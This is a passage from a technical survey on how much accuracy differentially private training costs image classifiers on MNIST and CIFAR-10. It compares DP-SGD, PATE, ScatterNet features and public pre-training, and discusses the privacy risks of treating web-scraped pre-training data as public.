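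PATE's result isn't directly comparable with DP-SGD's, for three reasons. First, PATE needs public images that resemble the private ones. The 2018 experiment used 5,000 digits from MNIST's own test set, without their labels. The linear ScatterNet classifier matched PATE's 98.5% accuracy at nearly the same ε without any public images.

PATE's ε also depends on how strongly the teachers agree on the dataset used. For the 2016 student with 100 labels, an analysis that ignores agreement gives ε ≈ 5.8 instead of 2.04. Because agreement depends on the private data, publishing the exact ε could leak a little information. Papernot and colleagues reported the exact value anyway in 2016 and estimated that the noise needed to publish it safely would have a scale of less than 0.5.

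Finally, giving test digits to the student left fewer for testing. The 2016 accuracy was measured on only 1,000 images, so chance can shift a score of 98% by about 0.9 points either way. The 2018 accuracy was measured on 5,000 images, with a margin of about 0.3 points.

### Gaps and error ratios

The following table compares four of these results with the unprotected baselines that their developers used.

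| Method | ε | Accuracy | Baseline | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with PCA, 2016 | 2 | 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| PATE, 2018 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Linear classifier on ScatterNet | 2.93 | 98.7% | 99.3% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| DP-SGD with tempered sigmoids | 2.93 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The three later methods lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, but each makes nearly twice as many mistakes as its baseline. The ScatterNet classifier makes about 130 errors in 10,000 digits, compared with about 70 for its baseline. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.1. The committee of 35 unprotected networks makes 23 errors, so the ScatterNet classifier makes almost six times as many. Whether the loss looks small depends on whether an application can tolerate the extra errors.

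Recent work has not reduced this accuracy loss much at ε ≈ 3. In 2026, Zhang trained networks from scratch with plain DP-SGD and with four variants that update only some of the parameters. The last column of the next table compares the best variant's accuracy with the 99.0% to 99.3% reached by the later non-private baselines above.

| ε | Plain DP-SGD | Best of the four variants | Approximate gap (points) |
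|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.44% | 97.79% | 1.2–1.5 |
| 3 | 97.99% | 98.33% | 0.7–1.0 |
| 8 | 98.60% | 98.98% | 0.0–0.3 |

Plain DP-SGD has improved a lot since 2016, when it reached only 97% accuracy at ε = 8. But at ε = 3, the best of these 2026 variants is still slightly less accurate than the 2020 linear ScatterNet classifier. The gap almost disappears at ε = 8, where the privacy guarantee is much weaker.

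### The ceiling effect

At moderate and loose privacy budgets, MNIST has a ceiling effect, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate good methods from better ones. At ε ≈ 3, eliminating the accuracy loss from private training would raise the ScatterNet classifier's score by only 0.6 points, or 60 test images. Most new methods recover only part of that loss, so their gains are even smaller.

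Differences of this size are hard to tell from chance. Suppose one method gets 98.5% and another 98.7% on the same 10,000 digits, so the second makes 20 fewer mistakes. If there are 100 digits that only one of them classifies correctly, the second is right on 60 and the first on 40. Two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The choice of training settings matters even more. For the ordinary convolutional network in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the best setting beat the median one by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the difference between most of the leading methods.

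Zhang tested whether it helps to choose the updated parameters by the size of their gradients instead of at random. On MNIST at ε = 8, choosing by gradient size was better by 0.02 points, less than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random seed. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was clear. Zhang therefore treats MNIST as nearly saturated and draws the main conclusions from CIFAR-10. *SMA-DP* (2026), which compares a new private training algorithm with seven others, has a similar result. Several of the algorithms quickly reached high accuracy on MNIST, and the new one finished close to the best of them.

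Having less training data doesn't necessarily bring the differences back. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with only 3,000 MNIST training images, a twentieth of the usual number. Accuracy was 97.5% without added noise and stayed above 97% at every noise level shown, so the noise lowered accuracy by about half a point at most. The privacy guarantee is approximate and stated in a different unit from ε, so this loss is hard to compare with the others.

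MNIST is more useful for comparing methods when the privacy budget is tight. Zhang quotes published results for SA-DP-SGD, a method that adapts the clipping bound during training. At ε = 1, it reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for plain DP-SGD and 97.8% for the best of Zhang's variants. At ε = 8, all three were between 98.6% and 99.0%, and SA-DP-SGD was more accurate than plain DP-SGD. The networks also differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the method. The spread of almost 5 points at ε = 1 is far too large to be chance, but the spread of 0.4 points at ε = 8 could easily come from differences in architecture or tuning.

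## How much does it cost on CIFAR-10 without outside data?

In 2023, the best networks trained only on CIFAR-10 classified about 85% of the test images correctly at ε = 8 and about 72% at ε = 1. The same architecture gets more than 94% right after ordinary training. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) reports both private results. In 2020, the best accuracy from scratch at a budget near ε = 8 was 66%. Most of the progress since then came from methods that help a network learn more in a limited number of noisy steps. As on MNIST, δ is 10⁻⁵ unless stated otherwise.

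### The 2016 experiment

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues used a network that was not trained from scratch to reach 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8. Networks trained from scratch did not match the result at ε = 2 until 2020, or the result at ε = 8 until 2022.

The network had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers of 384 units each and an output layer. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every image, and Abadi and colleagues had no efficient way to compute these for convolutional layers. They therefore trained the network without privacy on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with different photographs in 100 classes, which they treated as public. They copied the convolutional and fully connected layers from that network and kept the convolutional layers fixed. DP-SGD then trained only the output layer and one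 or both of the fully connected layers.

The non-private baseline of 80% used the same pretrained, fixed convolutional layers as the private networks, but its later layers were retrained on CIFAR-10 without clipping or noise. The private networks were 7 points less accurate than this baseline at ε = 8 and 13 points less accurate at ε = 2. The same architecture reaches 86% when all its layers learn from CIFAR-10 without privacy, so fixing the convolutional layers, which made private training practical, lowered accuracy by about 6 points even without noise. At ε = 8, the private network was 13 points below that 86% and more than 23 points below the best network of the time, which had 96.5% accuracy.

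### Fixed features beat learned ones

The first networks trained privately from scratch did worse than the 2016 network. Tramèr and Boneh list earlier results of 55.0% at ε = 3, 44.3% at ε = 6.78 and 53.0% at ε = 8. The best result they list is 66.2% at ε = 7.53, which Papernot and colleagues got with tempered sigmoids.

Tramèr and Boneh beat all of these with ScatterNet features. ScatterNet passes an image through two rounds of wavelet filters, which respond to edges and textures at eight angles. Its output changes little when an object shifts or rotates slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image, it produces 243 values at each point of an 8×8 grid, or 15,552 in total, about five times the number of pixel values in the image. The filters are fixed in advance and process each image separately, so they use none of the privacy budget.

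At ε = 3, a linear classifier on these features reached 67.0% accuracy, and a small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3%. The linear classifier matched the tempered-sigmoid network's 66.2% at ε = 2.6, which makes the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ more than 100 times smaller.

The fixed features also made accuracy less dependent on tuning. Tramèr and Boneh tried many training settings for each model at ε = 3:

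| Model | Worst setting | Median | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on ScatterNet | 59.5% | 65.4% | 67.0% |
| Convolutional network on ScatterNet | 57.3% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| Convolutional network on raw pixels | 39.4% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Even at its worst setting, the linear classifier was more accurate than the best version of the network that learned from raw pixels. This matters when the data is sensitive, because each extra trial to find a good setting reuses the private images.

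Fixed features can't adapt to the task, and the linear classifier reaches only 71.1% even without privacy. Tang and colleagues give the convolutional network's non-private accuracy as 73.8%. Privacy lowers accuracy by 4.1 points for the linear classifier and 4.5 for the convolutional network. The gap looks smaller than two points in De and colleagues' comparison because they compare the convolutional network's private accuracy, 69.3%, with the linear classifier's non-private accuracy.

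### Why fixed features won

Size probably doesn't explain the linear ScatterNet classifier's advantage over the ordinary network, even though DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. Tramèr and Boneh tried a smaller ordinary network with about as many parameters as the linear classifier and got hardly any improvement. On MNIST, the linear classifier was more accurate under DP-SGD despite having more parameters than the ordinary network, 40,000 compared with 26,000.

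Their experiments with learning rates gave a better explanation. At the low learning rate that DP-SGD needs, the ordinary network learned slowly even without noise, while the models on ScatterNet features learned quickly. The features already describe edges and textures, so the remaining task is simple enough to learn in small steps. Without privacy, the linear classifier reached 70.7% accuracy after 20 epochs, close to its maximum, when its features were normalised over the training set, but only 58.0% without any normalisation.

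If slow learning is the problem, more training steps should help the ordinary network. A larger private dataset allows more steps at the same ε and noise multiplier, because each image is less likely to be in any given batch. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by adding up to 500,000 photographs from Tiny Images to CIFAR-10's 50,000. They treated the added images as private and trained at ε = 3 on sets of 10,000 to 550,000 images. The ordinary network needed about ten times as much data as CIFAR-10 has to overtake the ScatterNet models.

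A model trained on CIFAR-10 labelled the added photographs, so the labels carry some information about the original training images. Tramèr and Boneh warn that the true privacy guarantee could therefore be slightly weaker than stated. They also note that collecting ten times more data may be feasible for an internet company but much harder in medicine.

### How ordinary networks caught up

In 2022, De and colleagues showed that better training could replace the extra data. They used Wide-ResNets. Trained without privacy, these networks reach over 94% accuracy with 16 layers and over 95% with 40. De and colleagues reasoned that anything that helps a network fit its training images in fewer steps without privacy will probably also raise its test accuracy with privacy. This agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's finding about learning speed.

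De and colleagues added the changes one at a time to a 40-layer network trained at ε = 8 and measured the effect of each. They held out 5,000 training images for validation, so these experiments did not use the official test set.

| Change, in the order added | Validation accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network without batch normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8% | – |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
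| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 augmentations per image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 |

More than half of the total gain comes from using group normalisation to repair the damage done by removing batch normalisation, which DP-SGD rules out.

Larger batches clearly helped at ε = 8, though they don't always help at a fixed ε because they usually require a larger noise multiplier.

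Weight standardisation shifts and rescales the weights of each convolutional filter to have a mean of zero and a standard spread. Like normalisation layers, it keeps the signals inside a deep network at a stable size. It depends only on the weights, not the images, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The 1.2-point gain in this experiment is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so the benefit is uncertain.

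Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. For CIFAR-10, De and colleagues cropped the images at random positions and randomly flipped them left to right. Ordinary training usually includes one altered copy of each image in a batch, but doing this under DP-SGD lowered accuracy. De and colleagues think the random alterations make the gradients more variable, so the network needs more steps than the privacy budget allows.

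They solved this by using several copies of each image in the same step. Clipping each copy's gradient separately would let one person's image influence the sum several times, which would increase the privacy cost. Instead, they average the gradients of all $K$ copies and clip the result:

$$\bar g_i = \mathrm{clip}_C\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $g_{i,j}$ is the gradient for copy $j$ of image $i$, and $\mathrm{clip}_C$ is the usual clipping to length $C$. The image still contributes a single vector of length at most $C$, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee. Accuracy kept rising as De and colleagues increased $K$ from 2 to 32 in a 16-layer network.

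Parameter averaging means that the final network uses a running average of the parameters from many steps, with more weight on recent ones:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta$$

The constant $\beta$ is slightly below 1. Averaging cancels some of the noise that the latest steps have added to the parameters. It doesn't use any more of the privacy budget, because the privacy accounting already covers an attacker who sees the parameters after every step. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 to 0.2 points.

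The gains in the table depend on the order in which De and colleagues added the changes. Weight standardisation, for example, helps most with large batches, so it might have looked useless if they had added it earlier. The total gain of almost 29 points is more reliable than the gain credited to any one technique.

### Results on the test set

De and colleagues then retrained their networks on all 50,000 training images and measured accuracy on the official test set. The table compares the results with those of the convolutional network on ScatterNet features.

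| ε | ScatterNet features | Wide-ResNet, 16 layers | Wide-ResNet, 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| 4 | – | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 6 | – | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| 8 | – | 79.5% | 81.4% |

Some later papers give De and colleagues' accuracy at ε = 1 as 56.4%, and others give it as 56.8%. Both numbers are correct, because they come from networks of different depths. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, so we can't tell from it which depth is better at that budget. At ε = 8, the deeper network is clearly better.

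The 40-layer network overtook the ScatterNet model at ε = 3 without additional images. The tenfold data requirement that Tramèr and Boneh found is therefore specific to their small convolutional network and the training methods of 2020. De and colleagues used much more computation instead of more data. Their best result used batches of 16,384 images with 32 altered copies of each, so every step processed about 524,000 images.

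At ε = 1 and ε = 2, ScatterNet's fixed features still gave higher accuracy. De and colleagues suggest that the model does well there because it needs few updates. Other new designs helped mainly at loose privacy budgets. Klause and colleagues added an extra normalisation step to De and colleagues' techniques and reached 82.5% at ε = 8. Hölzl and colleagues used equivariant networks, whose features change predictably when an image is rotated or reflected. They reached 81.6% at ε = 8 but only 60.6% at ε = 1, almost the same as the ScatterNet model's 60.3%. Between 2020 and early 2023, the best accuracy near ε = 8 rose by about 16 points, while the best accuracy at ε = 1 hardly changed.

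### Features learned from random images

Tang and colleagues improved accuracy at strict budgets by giving the network a better starting point. They first trained it on artificial images from an image generator whose own parameters were random. The generator had never learned from photographs, so its images show coloured shapes and textures but no recognisable objects. The method has three phases:

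1. The network learns general visual features from the artificial images, without labels. It learns to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. This phase uses no private data and therefore has no privacy cost.
2. DP-SGD trains a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 images, using the features from phase 1 without changing them. This takes 96 steps and a small part of the privacy budget.
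3. DP-SGD trains all the parameters with the rest of the budget, so the features adapt to real photographs.

With the 16-layer Wide-ResNet, the method reached 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1, 80.0% at ε = 3 and 85.3% at ε = 8. De and colleagues' accuracy with the same network was 15.5 points lower at ε = 1 and 5.8 points lower at ε = 8. A 40-layer version was less than two points more accurate than the 16-layer one and took about twice as long to train.

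Good starting parameters help more when the noise is stronger. Tang and colleagues compared training that started from the learned features with training that started from random parameters. Without noise, the learned features raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, because a network has time to learn such features from the photographs during training. With the noise for ε = 1, they raised it by 12.5 points. After the start, both networks improved at about the same rate, so the one that began with the learned features stayed ahead.

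The linear classifier in phase 2 works well under strong noise because it has few parameters. By itself, it reached 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, about the same as De and colleagues' networks at ε = 1. But even without noise it reached only 74.05%, hardly better than the ScatterNet model, so the artificial images did not produce much better fixed features than wavelets. The larger advantage came from adapting the features in phase 3. Skipping phase 2 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points at ε = 1 and by 0.8 points at ε = 8.

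Tang and colleagues describe their method as training from scratch, although the network also trains on artificial images from outside CIFAR-10. This seems reasonable for measuring how much accuracy privacy protection takes away, because nobody's data went into those images. A hospital could use them without checking whether a public dataset resembles its own scans or contains private photographs. Like a ScatterNet, the method includes human knowledge about what images look like. The way the artificial images are made also affects accuracy, which ranged from 59% to 68% at ε = 1 with a smaller network and only a linear classifier.

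### The size of the gap

The next table compares private and ordinary training of the same 16-layer Wide-ResNet. The gaps and error ratios are minimums, because De and colleagues give the ordinary network's accuracy only as "over 94%".

| Training method | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy with clipping but no noise | Gap to ordinary training (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | 1 | 56.8% | 88.9% | over 37.2 | over 7.2 |
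| De and colleagues | 8 | 79.5% | 88.9% | over 14.5 | over 3.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1 | 72.3% | 91.7% | over 21.7 | over 4.6 |
| Tang and colleagues | 8 | 85.3% | 91.7% | over 8.7 | over 2.4 |

The column for training without noise, which comes from Tang and colleagues, helps separate the causes of the accuracy loss. With De and colleagues' method, removing the noise but keeping the clipping raises accuracy by 9.4 points at ε = 8 and by 32.1 points at ε = 1. Noise therefore causes most of the gap at both budgets, which supports De and colleagues' view that noise does more harm than the bias from clipping.

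Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to clipping, but some of it may arise because the ordinary network benefits from batch normalisation and other standard techniques, such as weight decay, that private training leaves out.

The measured accuracy loss again depends on the baseline. At ε = 8, Tang and colleagues find a gap of about 6 points between their private network and the same method without noise, which reaches 91.7%. They conclude that CIFAR-10 leaves little room for improvement. Compared with ordinary training, the gap is more than 8.7 points, and the private network makes more than twice as many mistakes.

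Private training reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, whether we compare points lost or error ratios. At ε ≈ 3, the best MNIST models lose 0.6 to 0.9 points and make about 1.9 times as many errors as their baselines. At ε = 3, Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network loses more than 14 points and makes over 3.3 times as many errors as the ordinary network. MNIST's high baseline accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain its small gap.

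### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report improvements over plain DP-SGD, but these are either small or depend on information that training from scratch doesn't allow.

*DP-MicroAdam* (2025) introduces a private version of Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step length for each parameter separately. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD at every tested budget above ε = 1, but less competitive at the strictest budget. It also beat several other private versions of Adam.

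*Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change. It starts from the problem Tramèr and Boneh identified, that slow learning wastes the privacy budget. The loss of a deep network is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Ordinary gradient steps tend to zigzag across the steep directions and make little progress along the flat ones. Natural gradient descent corrects for this with a matrix $F$ that estimates how strongly the network's predictions change in each direction.

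The difficulty is that clipping and noise treat all directions alike, which would undo the correction. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each gradient with $F^{-1/2}$ first, then clip it and add noise, and finally apply $F^{-1/2}$ again:

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{B}\,F^{-1/2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C\big(F^{-1/2} g_i\big) + z\Big)$$

This makes steps longer in flat directions and shorter in steep ones. The rescaling would also magnify the noise enormously in almost flat directions, so Li and colleagues set a lower limit on the curvature values in $F$. At ε = 1, their method reached DP-SGD's highest accuracy in 42.8% as many steps. Under the accountant's relation, a training run of that length needs about 35% less noise per step.

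However, estimating $F$ from the private images would use up much of the privacy budget, so Li and colleagues estimate it from 500 public images taken from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This is only about 1% of the size of the private dataset, but the method is therefore not strictly from scratch. They compare their method with DP-SGD and with other methods that use the same 500 images, but not with Tang and colleagues' method.

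The highest recent accuracies come from methods that protect less than DP-SGD does. Monir and Ghinita (2024) reached 79.0% at ε = 4.46, and Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reached 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8. Both methods are designed to protect only the images and treat the labels as public. DP-SGD protects each image and its label together, so their results are not comparable with DP-SGD results at the same ε. The difference would matter in a hospital, where the label may be the patient's diagnosis. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger.

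Rao and colleagues' privacy proof also seems to have a gap. Their method randomises the network's class probabilities for each training image, then computes gradients without clipping them or adding noise to them. The proof assumes that these gradients depend on the image only through the randomised probabilities. But the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on the layer's inputs, which in the first layer are the image's pixels, and randomising the output does not hide those. Unless a further argument accounts for this dependence, the stated ε does not limit what the finished network can reveal about a training image, and the 83.0% accuracy at ε = 1 can't count as a differentially private result even for the images alone.

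## Does pre-training on public data remove the cost?

On CIFAR-10, pre-training removes most of the accuracy loss. De and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without privacy protection and then on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. It reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 38 points more than their best network trained from scratch. However, the privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 is also a favourable test, because ImageNet contains photographs of the same kinds of objects.

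### Learning first, adding noise later

Developers first train a network on a large dataset that they treat as public, without clipping, noise or a limit on the number of steps. They then replace its final layer with a new one for the private task and continue training with DP-SGD on the private data. They can train only the new layer, using the rest of the network as a fixed feature extractor, or fine-tune all the layers. The pre-trained parameters don't depend on any private image, so pre-training uses none of the privacy budget.

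Pre-training helps because private training allows few useful steps. When De and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with batches of 4,096 images, accuracy peaked at about 2,500 noisy steps. They pre-trained a larger network on public data for 240,000 steps. A pre-trained network can do well with few noisy steps because it starts with good features, as Tramèr and Boneh's ScatterNet models do.

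Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, suggest another reason. They think the loss of a deep network has many valleys, or "basins", some deeper than others, and that training must first find a good basin and then move to its bottom. At the start, the gradient may point only weakly towards a good basin, so noise can easily send the network into a worse one.

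They constructed an artificial task for which they can prove that public data helps in this way. The proof relies on known results about estimating a mean from $n$ examples. Without privacy, the squared error is of order $1/n$. With privacy, the worst-case error is of order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n^2} + \frac{1}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The task has two parts, and training makes progress on the second only after it has roughly solved the first. The first part has $p^4$ dimensions, for some whole number $p$. The second has only $p$ dimensions, but its errors count $p$ times as much. With $p$ public examples, $p^2$ private examples and ε = 1, the errors are of the following order:

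| | Public examples only | Private examples only |
|---|---|---|
| First part | $1/p$ | $p^4/p^4 = 1$ |
| Second part | $p \cdot 1/p = 1$ | $p\,(p/p^4 + 1/p^2) \approx 1/p$ |

A model trained only on the public data fails on the second part of the task, and one trained only on the private data fails on the first. Training on the public examples and then privately on the others reduces both errors to about $1/p$. Ganesh and colleagues note that a larger private dataset would solve the task without public data. They also designed the task so that training on both datasets would succeed where either alone fails, and real image classification may not share this property.

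Their experiments on CIFAR-10 give the idea some support. In one, they treated 2,000 images as public and allowed 200 epochs of ordinary training on them, before or after the private training. Accuracy was highest when all 200 epochs came before the private training. But this may instead be because ordinary training on so few images at the end overwrites some of what the network has learned privately.

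A second experiment is more direct because it involves no public data. Ganesh and colleagues reduced the noise in either the first or the last epoch of private training. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first epoch and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1, the difference was only 0.4 points, hardly more than the variation between runs. Early steps seem more sensitive to noise, but changing a single epoch doesn't measure how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from that sensitivity.

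### Results with different public datasets

The accuracy of the private network depends heavily on the public data and on the network trained with it. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 67% at ε = 2 with CIFAR-100 as public data, and Papernot and colleagues later reached 72% in the same setting. Tramèr and Boneh reached 80.0% by using DP-SGD only to train a linear classifier on features from a deep network trained on CIFAR-100. That classifier gets 84% without privacy. They attribute most of their improvement to a better pre-trained network, since the set-up behind the 72% result reached only 75% without privacy.

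With ImageNet as the public dataset, Tramèr and Boneh's linear classifier reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with 95% without privacy. The network that supplied its features was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. The results don't show whether ImageNet's advantage over CIFAR-100 comes from its size, its content or the different network.

De and colleagues did use ImageNet's labels. They shrank the photographs to 32×32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and pre-trained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet on them. They then compared training only the last layer with fine-tuning the whole network:

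| ε | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 96.6% |

Their summary of the same experiments gives 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8, so other papers quote either pair of numbers. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

Fine-tuning the whole network was better at every privacy budget, even though DP-SGD then adds noise to every parameter. The quality of the pre-trained network also mattered. A deeper but narrower Wide-ResNet was 5 percentage points less accurate than the 28-layer network on the shrunken ImageNet photographs, and it reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, one point below the 28-layer network.

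A small public dataset can help if it closely resembles the private one. Ganesh and colleagues cite a result where treating 4% of CIFAR-10's training images as public raised accuracy at ε = 2 from 64.9% to 72.0%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*DP-MicroAdam* reports fine-tuning results for three sizes of DeiT, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three were pre-trained on ImageNet. The table compares them with Tramèr and Boneh's linear classifiers. The baseline for each result is the same pre-trained network or feature extractor, adapted to CIFAR-10 without privacy protection.

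| Public data | Model | ε | Accuracy | Baseline | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Linear classifier | 2 | 80.0% | 84% | 4 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, no labels | Linear classifier | 2 | 92.7% | 95% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Tiny | 8 | 92.5% | 97.2% | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Small | 8 | 96.2% | 98.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Base | 8 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 1.9 |

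DeiT-Base loses only 1.4 points, but it still makes almost twice as many mistakes as its baseline, 286 in 10,000 images compared with 147. The best private MNIST models have about the same error ratio at ε ≈ 3. The larger DeiT networks lose less accuracy than the smaller ones, even though the noise covers more parameters.

The private training algorithm affected accuracy less than the size of the network did. With DeiT-Base, two methods that update only a small part of the network reached 97.05% and 96.30%, compared with 97.14% for DP-MicroAdam. With DeiT-Tiny, one of these two methods was 1.2 points more accurate than DP-MicroAdam.

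Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, avoid DP-SGD altogether. They train a classifier on synthetic data instead:

1. A public image encoder converts each private image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Similar images get similar embeddings. The encoder is a variant of CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions on the web.
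2. Within each class, a differentially private algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. The system then estimates the mean and spread of each cluster, with added noise.
3. The system draws synthetic embeddings from normal distributions with these means and spreads.
4. A small two-layer network learns from the synthetic embeddings by ordinary training.

Creating the synthetic embeddings uses the privacy budget. Developers can then train any number of classifiers on them without using any more of it.

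The classifier reached 96.6% accuracy on real test images at ε = 1 and 97.0% at ε = 8. When Zhou and colleagues converted the embeddings into synthetic images and trained a network on those, accuracy was lower, between 89.7% and 90.6%.

Zhou and colleagues present their embedding results as the best so far, ahead of De and colleagues' 94.8% and 96.6% at the same budgets. But Zhou and colleagues' encoder learned from a different and much larger public dataset, so the advantage may not come from the synthetic data. De and colleagues also mention that Bu and colleagues reached 96.7% at ε = 1 in 2022 by privately fine-tuning a large network pre-trained on ImageNet. DP-MicroAdam's 97.1% at ε = 8 is also slightly higher than Zhou and colleagues' result.

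### What does the private data add?

The accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report rises by only 0.4 points between ε = 1 and ε = 8, which suggests that most of it comes from the public encoder. Testing a model that uses no private data is one way to check this. CLIP can classify images without further training, called zero-shot classification, by comparing an image with a short text for each class and picking the class whose text fits best. Adding or removing a CIFAR-10 training image can't change the result, so zero-shot classification satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

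*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 91.6% for the ViT-B/16 version and 96.2% for the larger ViT-L/14. Mokhtari and colleagues argue that researchers should track such results. Otherwise, a method with unrestricted public data could count as the best private method even though a model that has seen no private data is more accurate.

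Some impressive private results look weaker when compared with zero-shot accuracy. At ε = 1, De and colleagues' network is less accurate than zero-shot ViT-L/14, although the network had far less public data to learn from. Zhou and colleagues' classifier, also at ε = 1, gets only about 40 more test images right than zero-shot ViT-L/14. Private data helped more with the smaller ViT-B/16. Mokhtari and colleagues trained small classifiers on its features at ε = 3 and apparently reached about 94.8%, some 3 points above ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy.

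Mokhtari and colleagues also report a zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% for ViT-G/14, a still larger CLIP-type model, but this number is probably an AUC. If it were an accuracy, private training could add almost nothing. Their tables list the CIFAR-10 results for ViT-B/16 as pairs, such as 99.75 with 94.57 in brackets. The first number can't plausibly be the accuracy if the second is, and they use AUC for their medical datasets. An accuracy of 99.75% would also mean only 25 mistakes in 10,000 images, while the best non-private result that Zhou and colleagues list, from a network trained on CIFAR-10's own labels, is 99.5%, or 50 mistakes.

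AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With ten classes, one can compute it for each class and take the average. It is often much higher than accuracy. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a 45% probability of being a cat and 50% of being a dog. This is a mistake when measuring accuracy, but it barely lowers the AUC for the class "cat", because nearly all photographs of other things get a much lower probability of being a cat. ViT-G/14 may well be more accurate than ViT-L/14, but we can't tell from the 99.75% by how much. The 96.2% is a safer target for private methods.

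### Is public data really free?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to treating pre-training data as if its use carried no privacy risk. A person may have put their photograph or phone number online for one purpose without agreeing to its use in machine learning, or someone else may have posted it without their knowledge. The language model GPT-2 could complete a sentence with a real man's phone number, which it had learned from a public document. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 with a very small ε and call the result private, but the fine-tuned model could still reveal the number. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases would make people distrust differential privacy even where it protects all the data, as in a census.

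Their most striking examples are language models, which can output their training text directly. An image classifier outputs only class probabilities, so the danger is smaller, but membership inference attacks still apply to it. The pre-training data can be sensitive. ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity, and the creators of LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, took it down because it had unintentionally indexed child sexual abuse material.

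One argument for the method is that practitioners use pre-trained models. Tramèr and colleagues themselves call pre-training the standard way to get the best results, even when privacy is not a concern. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), an overview of the field, describes public pre-training followed by private fine-tuning as an effective approach, and Mokhtari and colleagues call private fine-tuning of CLIP a common use case. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) includes a pre-trained network in its CIFAR-10 experiments for realism.

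This is a good reason to measure the accuracy of pre-trained networks. If a hospital would use a pre-trained network anyway, fine-tuning it with DP-SGD protects the patients without further exposing anyone in the public dataset. But that doesn't justify calling the whole network private, which is the practice Tramèr and colleagues mainly object to. They suggest pre-training on carefully selected data or on data from people who have consented. It is unclear whether this would work as well, because much of the benefit currently comes from huge, unselected collections.

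A second objection, from Tramèr and colleagues, is that all ten CIFAR-10 classes also occur in ImageNet. A network pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and airplanes, so private training mainly has to adapt it to small, blurry pictures. High accuracy may therefore reflect better public features and be weak evidence of how well a method learns something new from private data. The overlap is even greater in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, where the public and private images are two random halves of CIFAR-10's training set.

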